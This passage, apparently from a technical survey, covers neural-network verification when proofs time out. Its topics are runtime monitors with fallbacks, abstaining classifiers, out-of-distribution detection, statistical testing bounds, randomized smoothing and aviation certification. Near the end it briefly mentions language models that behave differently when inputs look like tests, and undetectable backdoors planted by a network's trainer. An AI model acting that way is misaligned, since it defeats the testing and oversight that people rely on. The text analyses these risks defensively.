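This argument doesn't involve the network's weights, so an "unknown" verdict on the network doesn't weaken it. But it assumes that the brakes work and that the measured distance is right. If the distance comes from a second network that finds obstacles in camera images, the monitor can fail whenever that network does.

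The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the network takes over again only once the system is safe and stable. If control returned at the same distance that triggered braking, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, so a designer would require a larger distance for the return.

Some systems run a verifier during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that verify each proposed sequence of commands and follow a stored safe plan if the check times out. For example, a vehicle could always store a proved plan such as "drive on for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a halt". If the verifier proves a new plan safe in time, the new plan replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the vehicle follows the stored plan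 and brakes. This applies default deny to single commands, so a timeout causes a short stop instead of blocking the whole deployment.

### Falling back where the proof is missing

When a verifier splits a region and then times out, the monitor can switch to the fallback whenever the live input lies in one of the pieces the verifier left undecided. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) gives a general version of this idea for classifiers. If a classifier g is known to be stable on part of the input space, a new classifier returns g(x) there and ⊥, meaning "no reliable prediction", everywhere else.

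Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built a monitor of this kind for ACAS Xu, with the original lookup table as the fallback:

1. They cut the input space into boxes whose corners are entries in the table.
2. For each box, they listed the advisories that the table gives at the corners. The property to prove was that the network gives no other advisory anywhere in the box.
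3. DeepPoly, a fast incomplete verifier, settled the easier boxes in about 15 minutes. Two complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, then spent between 48 and 63 hours on the rest, depending on the network.
4. Wherever a proof was missing, they kept the table's entries for that box in a "safety net".
5. In flight, a check module looks up the box that contains the current encounter. It uses the safety net if the box is there and the network if it isn't.

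An unknown box and a violated box get the same treatment, and each costs only a little memory.

The experiment fixed the time to loss of vertical separation at zero seconds, the aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second, and the intruder's at 414. That left three varying inputs and 304,000 boxes. If both speeds also varied, there would be 121 times as many boxes, and at the same rate the complete verifiers would take eight to ten months. Damour and colleagues chose these speeds because they are the worst case most of the time, but not always, so some encounters have no guarantee.

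*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks in the two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases, and that their safety nets took 162 and 39 kilobytes. Storing a box's corners takes 24 bytes, so these safety nets could hold at most 2.2 and 0.5 percent of the boxes. That suggests the verifiers proved at least 97.8 and 99.5 percent. The proved share can be higher than the agreement rate because, when a box's corners have different advisories, the network may give any of them.

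The memory saving is less certain. Christensen and colleagues put the networks at 122 and 218 megabytes, which looks far too high. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) gives 53 kilobytes for one of the original networks, or about 2.4 megabytes for all 45. It also cites a later estimate that the networks and safety net replacing one 944-megabyte table need at least 65 megabytes. That would save up to 93 percent of the memory, but the estimate keeps one input fixed.

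The fallback matters most in dangerous encounters. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the original networks with every entry in the table. The networks agreed with 92 to 99 percent of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57 to 70 percent of the entries that require a turn. A simulation with mostly harmless encounters would hide this weakness. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) also found the networks unsafe when they steer the aircraft repeatedly without a safety net.

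A monitor based on a list of boxes can also fail. A sensor error can place the aircraft in a proved box when it is really in an open one, so the designer should enlarge the open boxes by the possible error. A false proof marks a dangerous box as safe, so the monitor would not trigger the fallback there, and nothing in flight would reveal the mistake.

### Later versions of the ACAS Xu design

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues fitted the design into a certification argument for a planned aviation standard. Christensen and colleagues released the first public implementation, for simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems.

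| System | Networks | Safety net | Total | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| Vertical | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

One system avoids verification by rounding every encounter to the nearest entry in the table. The network then runs only on a finite list of inputs, and its developers tested all of them, 53,792 for each of 40 horizontal networks and about four million for each of nine vertical ones. Any input that a network gets wrong goes into the safety net, so the system gives correct results even with a poor network if the safety net is large enough. A decision takes less than 60 microseconds on average on a desktop computer, and the system must make one per second.

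The rounding weakens the guarantee. The horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, about 9 degrees apart, so the system may give advice for a bearing that is off by more than 4 degrees. The original system interpolates between entries instead of rounding, and Damour and colleagues proved agreement over whole boxes. The small sizes also come from simplified tables. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states in each part.

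Boniol and colleagues removed the network entirely and stored the tables' advice as binary decision diagrams, which test individual bits of the input and merge branches that lead to the same answers. Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and matches all of the nearly 90 million entries in its table. For an encounter with one intruder, saving memory is therefore no longer a good reason to use a network. However, the diagrams don't store the advisories' scores, which the system needs to combine advice about several intruders.

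The diagrams can also be used to check the fallback itself. The table obeys the "weak left" rule for which Katz and colleagues found a counterexample, so falling back to the table would correct that error. But the rule against strong turns at large vertical separation, on which Reluplex timed out, fails in two of the five tables, so exact agreement with the table doesn't ensure that the system follows every rule.

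### Classifiers that abstain

A list of open boxes is impractical for photographs, which have thousands of dimensions, but a monitor can check robustness around each image as it arrives. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds this check into the classifier:

1. From the weights, compute a number K that limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves.
2. Run the network on the live input and find the gap between the top score and each rival.
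3. If every gap is larger than K × ε, no change of size ε can alter the class, so return the class.
4. Otherwise return an extra class, "robustness violation", which means that the classifier abstains.

If the smallest gap is 1.8 and K is 12, the classifier answers at ε = 0.1, because the gap can shrink by at most Kε = 1.2. At ε = 0.2 the gap could shrink by 2.4, so the classifier abstains. Training rewards accuracy and discourages abstention. The check adds little time to an ordinary run, so it can meet a fixed deadline, whereas branch and bound on a live image often can't.

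The aim is global robustness, meaning two inputs within ε of each other never get different classes unless the classifier abstains on at least one. Checking each input at radius ε/2 is enough. If both inputs pass, the point halfway between them lies in both checked regions, so all three points have the same class.

Published accuracy figures give lower and upper bounds on how often such a classifier would abstain. It must abstain on every image that the network classifies correctly but that has no proof, and it may also abstain on images that the network misclassifies. The table gives these bounds for networks from Melis and colleagues (the digits) and Ladner and colleagues (the rest), using a check at the full radius ε.

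| Images | ε | Correct answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 98.5% | 0.7–1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 66.0% | 17.5–34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.5% | 21.7–64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 27.8% | 13.4–72.2% |

For digits, a person could easily handle the rejected images. On CIFAR-10, at least one image in six would go to the fallback, even at the smaller radius. These proofs took up to 1,000 seconds each, so the same networks would abstain more often under a real-time limit.

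Certifying a weaker property can reduce abstention. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) describes how to certify that the set of highest-scoring classes stays the same, even if their order changes. This is enough if, for example, the top two classes are dog breeds and the application only has to detect a dog.

The check can't catch a mistake that is robust. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain by pushing inputs close to a decision boundary, which may be enough to shut down a service. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that an attack can fail simply because the model abstains. Reports of successful defence therefore need to include the abstention rate.

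Errors in the certifier are a further risk. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that attackers could exploit unsound results from earlier implementations. Some of these implementations estimated K by power iteration, which can stop at too low a value and lead the certifier to approve inputs it should reject. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved it correct.

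### Inputs unlike the training data

Networks tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, so many monitors measure how unusual an input looks. These are out-of-distribution monitors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined one with two other checks on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

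1. Before the network runs, a rule checks that the aircraft's position and angles fall within a permitted approach cone.
2. The out-of-distribution monitor compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images, and rejects extreme values.
3. After the network runs, another monitor compares its internal values with those from correct detections in training.

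The checks cover different failures. Fog or a blurred lens doesn't change the aircraft's position, so the position rule can't detect either. Dario and colleagues also removed the training images from outside the approach cone, which left 7,868 of 12,212. A monitor fitted to all of them could have classified forbidden conditions as familiar.

Unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error. Dario and colleagues stress that a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on one that resembles its training data. Adversarial examples can be failures of the second kind, because the changes made to the original image may be too small for people to notice.

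Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured how much this matters for an object detector that has to find people. They called an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person, then tested whether monitors could pick out the unsafe images. The monitors included three established out-of-distribution methods (GRAM, KNN and ViM) and their own method, KGFP, which learns from images where the detector is known to have missed someone. KGFP compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network.

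The ranking score in the table is the probability that a monitor rates a random unsafe image as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The other columns show the share of people the detector found in the images each monitor accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues set each monitor's threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs and used the same threshold for the other images.

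| Monitor | Ranking score, ordinary photos | People found, ordinary photos | People found, bad weather | People found, six unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| KNN | 54.3% | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 53.3% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| KGFP | 92.9% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the established methods were hardly better than guessing. KGFP cut the share of missed people from 35.7 to 15.5 percent, but it had the advantage of training on labelled failures. On the unfamiliar images, such as sketches, cartoons and tattoos, the detector still missed about two-thirds of the people in the images that KGFP accepted.

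A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is also high for continuous operation. A camera that takes ten images a second would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, though many would come in bursts because consecutive images are similar. *RAPT* (2026) sets a stricter limit for humanoid robots, allowing false alarms in only 0.5 percent of test episodes. At that limit, its monitor's detection rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. Earlier methods did relatively better on the ranking score, so a good ranking score doesn't guarantee a useful monitor when false alarms must be rare.

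A high detection rate can be equally misleading without the false-alarm rate. A monitor that ignores its input and raises an alarm 95 percent of the time detects 95 percent of anomalies, but it also raises false alarms on about 95 percent of normal inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares monitors for learned controllers on nine kinds of anomaly, therefore reports the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection. For one kind of anomaly, the monitor with the fewest false alarms had a lower ranking score than another monitor.

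A monitor that checks each input separately can miss a slow change in conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends also looking for shifts across many inputs, which can be a reason to retrain the network and revise its safety case.

### How much a monitor reduces the risk

If the fallback always works, the risk formula is

hazard rate ≤ rate of violations × probability that the monitor misses one.

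The sign is ≤ because a missed violation may do no harm. If the network breaks its property once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 percent of violations, at most one violation per 100,000 hours goes undetected.

The miss probability must be the one for violations that occur in operation. Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of violations on strange-looking inputs and 80 percent of violations on familiar-looking inputs. In its tests, 95 percent of the violations came from strange-looking inputs, so it missed 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80% = 4.95 percent. The table shows what happens in operation, with one violation per 1,000 hours in every row.

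| Violations in operation | Missed | Hours per undetected violation |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in the tests | 4.95% | about 20,200 |
| Half on familiar-looking inputs | 40.5% | about 2,470 |
| All on inputs that also fool the monitor | 100% | 1,000 |

Multiplying the network's average failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate, which would give 20,200 hours in every case, is correct only if the two fail independently. A monitor that uses the same camera, training data or internal features as the network is likely to fail on some of the same inputs, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool both.

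Developers should therefore test a monitor on the network's own errors. Dario and colleagues do this with three measures. Safety gain measures the dangerous images that the monitor rejects, residual hazard measures the dangerous images it accepts, and availability cost measures the safe images it rejects.

The fallback can fail too. If λ is the rate of violations, m the probability of a miss and q the probability that the fallback fails or starts too late, the limit becomes

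λ × [m + (1 − m) × q].

With m = 4.95 percent and q = 1 percent, the factor in brackets rises to 5.9 percent. An "unknown" verdict does not bound λ, so the formula gives a hazard rate only if other evidence bounds λ.

### Systems without a safe fallback

Stopping is not always a safe fallback. A car that brakes on a motorway can cause a collision, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Suppose false alarms cause ten handovers to the fallback an hour, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an accident. That adds an average of one accident every 2,000 hours, which may be more than the monitor prevents.

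Zimmermann and colleagues suggest a minimal-risk manoeuvre or a human operator as a fallback. A human operator needs time to understand the situation. If that takes ten seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in the meantime, so the monitor would have to raise the alarm that far ahead or the car would need an automatic manoeuvre to cover the delay.

Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, which also makes a network's output hard to check independently. A second network trained on similar data may repeat the first one's errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors, because plain copies can share the same design faults. For example, a laser scanner might detect an obstacle that the camera network misses. This is enough for braking even if the scanner can't tell a pedestrian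 from a post, but a scanner can't replace the camera network for reading traffic signs.

Restricting how a system operates can create a fallback. If the vehicle in the braking example can detect obstacles only 40 metres away, the switching rule limits its speed to about 19.3 metres per second. Below that speed, it can stop for any stationary obstacle its sensor detects. If fog cuts the range to 20 metres, the limit falls to about 13.4 metres per second, and the monitor must slow the vehicle before the fog gets that thick.

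## Accepting statistical evidence

When a verifier returns "unknown", a team can still test the network on random inputs to show that violations are rare. About 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of one violation per 1,000 inputs. A tighter bound needs proportionally more tests, and any bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs.

### Counting tests without a failure

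Let p be the probability that a random input violates the property. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. To claim a limit on p with 95 percent confidence, a team needs enough tests that a network at that limit would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time. Writing δ for this 5 percent and solving (1 − p)^n ≤ δ gives

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 tests. When p is small, n = 3/p is a good approximation at 95 percent confidence.

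| Limit on p | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 690,773 |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra tests than lowering the limit. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence takes 2.3 times as many tests, while dividing the limit by ten takes ten times as many.

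The 95 percent describes the test procedure and is not the probability that a network that passed is good. Suppose 90 percent of the networks a regulator receives have p = 0.001 and the rest are perfect. Only 5 percent of the flawed networks pass, but they make up 31 percent of all networks that pass.

A failure during the tests is a counterexample, so the verdict on the original query becomes "violated". The team can still argue that violations are rare, since one failure in 2,995 tests raises the upper limit on the violation probability p to only about 0.0016. If it retrains the network instead, the weights change and testing has to start over. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If a team retrains 20 times and every version has p = 0.001, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

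### Limits that testing can't reach

A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. By the formula, demonstrating this takes about 3 × 10^9 hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. The requirement isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it still leaves a chance of about 10 percent that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has such a failure in 30 years.

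Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish a failure rate as low as, for example, 10^−9 per ten-hour flight. One copy of a system with that rate would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

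Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system that receives one input per day would take 1.32 years if each input took 0.1 seconds to test. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of that time to compute its answers.

This part of the argument is weaker for small neural networks. ACAS Xu makes one decision per second, so 3 × 10^9 hours contain about 10^13 decisions. A computer that tested a million decisions a second would finish in about four months. Butler and Finelli also count the time needed to judge whether each answer is right, but checking an answer against a formal property takes almost no time. Producing 10^13 realistic encounters is harder. At a limit of 10^−9, a small flaw in the simulator could matter more than the sampling error.

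Engineers could multiply small probabilities instead, but only if the failures are independent. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, independent failures would defeat a majority vote on only 3 in 10^12 inputs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test for independence at this level. Suppose each program fails once in 10^5 hours and two fail together once in 10^7 hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, even though joint failures are about a thousand times as common as independence predicts. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, which found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

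Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts from a form of complete ignorance, the probability of t more hours without a failure after t₀ such hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 10^9. A stronger prior belief in its reliability raises these chances, but then the tests contribute little to them. In the simplest version of the model, an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that the system will survive a million must believe before testing that it has an even chance of surviving 999,000.

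They prefer to design systems that don't need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests can support that figure, and running that many is feasible for most networks.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior distribution is hard to justify, because few engineers have an opinion about the chance that p lies between, say, 10^−6 and 10^−5. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs that engineers can defend. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the method considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the most pessimistic result.

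One useful belief is that the software may have no faults at all. For a network, this means that the property holds everywhere and the verifier merely failed to prove it. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure of that and has no opinion about p otherwise. If the actual violation probability in the bad case is q, then after n passed tests the chance of a failure in the next m inputs is

0.1(1 − q)^n × [1 − (1 − q)^m] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^n].

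The method uses the value of q that makes this chance largest. A large q would probably have caused a failure in the tests, and a very small q is unlikely to cause a failure later, so the worst value lies in between. The table compares the result after 2,995 passed tests with the result from Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with inputs counted instead of hours.

| Further inputs | Chance of a failure, starting from ignorance | Worst case, starting 90% sure |
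|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.0013% |
| 2,995 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 9.8% |

The belief makes a large difference because a perfect network never fails, however long it runs. But over a million inputs, the worst-case probability of failure is almost the same as the 10 percent doubt the engineer started with, so the tests have added very little. Conservative Bayesian inference prevents an engineer from assuming more than the stated belief, but it can't supply evidence for that belief, so it answers Littlewood and Strigini only in part. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of this kind in a more general setting.

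The belief could come from earlier queries that one tool left undecided and another settled. On three of the VNN-COMP benchmarks discussed earlier, at least 90 percent of the properties that SuperSimple left undecided were true. On the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, nearly all such properties were false, so a team can use such a record only if nobody had a reason to hide a violation.

### Randomized smoothing

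Sampling can also support a claim about every input within a given distance. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a new one that averages over random noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) credits the guarantee for Gaussian noise to Cohen and colleagues (2019). In outline:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
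2. Run the network on each copy and count the votes for each class. A small separate batch determines which class to test, so that this choice doesn't bias the count.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit s on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class.
4. If s is above 1/2, return the class with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(s). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99, so with σ = 0.25 and s = 0.99 the radius is 0.58.

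The guarantee works because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. For any network, if the winning class has probability s, a move of length r leaves it with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, a move of 0.3 leaves the class with at least 87 percent of the votes on average. At 0.58 the guaranteed share falls to 50 percent, and beyond that another class could win.

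The radius measures Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 2/255 moves it by 0.43, so a radius of 0.58 covers the whole box used in many CIFAR-10 queries. Changing them by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, which is beyond that radius. For an image with 150,528 values, changing each by only 1/255 moves it by 1.52. Smoothing therefore suits limits on the total change better than limits on the change to each pixel.

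More samples increase the largest possible radius only slowly. The table assumes that every copy gets the same class, with σ = 0.25 and 99.9 percent confidence.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit s | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Abstention is the statistical form of "unknown". If 60 of 100 copies vote for a class, the true share could still be one half, so the classifier abstains. If 6,000 of 10,000 do, s is about 0.585 and the radius is 0.05. As with a timeout in a complete verifier, more computation can turn the abstention into an answer. But more samples won't help if no class has more than half of the votes on average.

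*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts abstentions against certified accuracy, just as timeouts lower a verifier's certified accuracy. In its experiments, robustness against actual attacks exceeded certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious confidence limit based on only 200 samples. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the attacks targeted a different model and the attack figures exclude inputs that were misclassified before any attack.

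The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The original could label an image correctly and mislabel it after a change of 0.001, as long as it mislabels few of the noisy copies. A team that certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the original has no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, it has to deploy the voting procedure, which runs the network many times for each decision, and the noise can reduce accuracy. Smoothing thus gives a statistical answer to a similar query about a different system and leaves the original query unanswered.

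Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks far too large for a verifier. The confidence level applies to each input separately, so at 99.9 percent, up to ten of 10,000 certificates may be wrong on average. Recent work tries to reduce the method's drawbacks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims at faster certification, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) moves away from a single noise level for all inputs.

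### Estimating and bounding rare violations

If one input in a million violates the property, plain sampling wastes nearly all its tests on inputs nowhere near a violation. Rare-event estimation approaches the violation in stages. It might find that a tenth of inputs have a margin below 5, that a tenth of those have a margin below 4, and so on. Six such stages reach a probability of one in a million, and at 1,000 samples per stage they take 6,000 tests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, cite Webb and colleagues (2019) for adaptive sampling that estimates violation probabilities. Working in stages relies on smaller margins leading towards a violation. If the only violations lie in an isolated pocket surrounded by large margins, the samples may never reach it, so the result is an estimate and not a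 guaranteed limit.

Branch and bound can give guaranteed limits on the probability of a violation if the team specifies how likely each input is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) cuts the input space into boxes and uses a fast verifier to sort them into proved, violated and undecided. The probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the violated boxes, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided ones. The algorithm keeps splitting the undecided boxes with the highest probability, and a user can stop it at any time and keep the current limits.

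Computing the exact probability is harder. Marzari and colleagues proved that it is #P-complete when all inputs are equally likely. Solving a #P problem means counting the certificates for an NP problem, rather than only deciding whether one exists. Boetius and colleagues compared their limits with exact rates from Marzari and colleagues' tool on the ACAS Xu rule about distant, much slower intruders. The first column of the table gives each network's position among the 45.

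| Network | Limits after 10 seconds | Limits after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

An ordinary verifier would return "violated" for all three networks, although their violation rates differ by a factor of 15. For rates this high, it is hard to improve on plain sampling. Testing ten thousand random inputs would estimate the first network's 1.43 percent rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, and would take well under a second on so small a network. The guaranteed limits are worth the extra time when sampling's 5 percent chance of error is unacceptable or the violations are too rare to sample.

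The number of inputs limits this method more than the number of neurons. In another test, Boetius and colleagues checked whether networks that predict income from census data treat men and women alike. With ten neurons, the check took less than 30 minutes for seven inputs but more than an hour for eight. With four inputs, the time barely changed as the network grew to 10,000 neurons, though the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated than the smaller ones. All runs used a desktop computer without a graphics card.

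Li and colleagues use a few samples to choose the cuts, so that the boxes follow the border between safe and unsafe inputs. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the undecided boxes held between 1.5 and 7.6 percent of the probability after 47 to 386 seconds. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons, they held between 8 and 65 percent after 13 to 34 seconds. The tool ignores boxes below a set probability, so a lower threshold and more time could narrow these limits.

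Images have too many inputs for splitting the range of each one to be practical. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, instead split on unstable neurons and bound the probability of each case. They report better results than earlier methods on problems with many inputs, including image classifiers.

### Combining a proof with samples

A partial proof can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose a verifier times out after proving the property on boxes that contain 99 percent of the input probability, and it has found no violation. The team draws 2,995 random inputs from the remaining 1 percent, and all of them pass. With 95 percent confidence, at most one in 1,000 inputs in that part violates the property, so over all inputs the violation probability is at most

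0.01 × 0.001 = 10^−5.

Sampling alone would need about 300,000 tests for the same limit. In general, if a share u of the probability is open, the team needs about 3u/p tests instead of 3/p. If the verifier has already found violated boxes, the team has to add their probability to the limit.

The saving depends on how the team gets its inputs. If the inputs come from recorded flights, the team still needs about 300,000 recordings to find 2,995 that fall in the open part, and saves only the work of testing the others. If the team can generate inputs directly inside the open boxes, it needs only 2,995 in total.

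Li and colleagues came close to the 99 percent in their best ACAS Xu run, which left 1.5 percent open and found no violation. With 2,995 passed tests, the limit would be 1.5 × 10^−5. On the hardest rocket-landing query, 65 percent remained open, so the same number of passed tests would give a limit of 6.5 × 10^−4, hardly better than the 10^−3 from sampling alone.

Tests on the undecided part may also fail. For the three networks in the table above, the exact rates imply that violations made up between a third and a half of the probability still undecided after an hour. The undecided boxes collect along the border between good and bad inputs, so random testing there would find a counterexample almost at once. The combined method gives a low limit only when the property holds or very nearly holds. Otherwise, it finds violations efficiently.

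### Tests that don't match use

All these limits assume that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose a collision-avoidance network never fails in routine encounters but fails in 1 percent of close ones. If one test encounter in 1,000 is close, p is 10^−5 and the network has a 97 percent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If one encounter in ten is close in actual use, p is 0.001, a hundred times as high.

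A team can allow for some mismatch between the tests and actual use. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the violation probability in use is at most c times the limit. But the tests give no limit for a kind of input that never occurred in them. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict one site's failure rate from another's. A language model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test also breaks the assumption that tests represent use.

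A partial proof is less sensitive to this problem. When conditions change, the proved boxes stay proved and only their probability changes. If the open part contains 5 percent of the inputs in use instead of 1 percent, the combined limit rises from 10^−5 to 5 × 10^−5, provided the mix of inputs within that part stays the same.

The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 2,995 images in five minutes, but neighbouring images are nearly identical. If every run of 100 images amounts to one test, the team has only about 30 tests, and the limit on p rises from 0.1 to 9.5 percent. The safest remedy is to sample separate journeys or encounters instead of individual images. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that conservative Bayesian inference can work without assuming independence.

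### Inputs chosen to cause a failure

A correct statistical limit on p can still offer no protection against an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a network misclassifies an image once the pixel values have moved, on average, a tenth of the permitted distance in a harmful direction. An attacker who knows the direction can move every pixel value that far. Random changes mostly cancel out over 3,072 pixel values, so fewer than one random test in 10^20 would find the mistake. At a billion tests a second, finding it would take more than 3,000 years on average.

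Randomized smoothing protects against inputs chosen by an attacker, because its randomness comes from noise that the defender adds. No change within the certified radius will alter the smoothed classifier's answer, apart from the small chance that the certificate is wrong. Testing the original network on random inputs doesn't give this protection, because it relies on the inputs being random and an attacker can choose them.

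Backdoors are the extreme case. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Wurm, showed that under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Unlike the worst-case hardness of finding triggers, this result concerns networks that someone has built to deceive the tester. Such a network could pass any feasible number of random tests and still fail whenever its maker wants it to. A better estimator or a more careful prior wouldn't reveal the backdoor either.

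Default deny would stop such a network even if nobody found the trigger, because a sound verifier can't prove a property on a region where the backdoor breaks it. A team that accepts random tests instead needs a separate reason to trust whoever trained the network, such as control over the training data and training run.

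## What regulators and AI laboratories do when a proof is missing

No regulator appears to have written a rule specifically for an "unknown" verdict from a neural network verifier. Aviation authorities expect evidence of robustness. If that evidence falls short, they expect an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor with a fallback. The EU's AI Act requires tests against probabilistic thresholds. Nobody can yet prove useful properties of a whole large language model, so developers base release decisions on test results, monitoring and written arguments about risk.

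### Aircraft

Developers of airborne software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, and its 2011 supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods. Under DO-333, a developer can replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, provided the analysis is sound, but it doesn't have to be complete. If the analysis can't establish a property, the developer gets no credit for it and has to verify the requirement another way, normally by testing. An "unknown" therefore creates extra work for the developer but doesn't by itself prevent certification.

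Testing is a weaker substitute for proof in neural networks than in ordinary software. DO-178C's criteria for a set of tests include how much of the program's code they run, because an untested branch of ordinary software may contain a fault. A network's code is mostly the same few loops of multiplication and addition, and a few inputs will run all of it whatever the weights are. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network behaves well.

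The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill this gap. Gabreau and colleagues prepared their ACAS Xu argument for this standard. The standard was still a draft in November 2025, so applicants could not yet certify a product against it.

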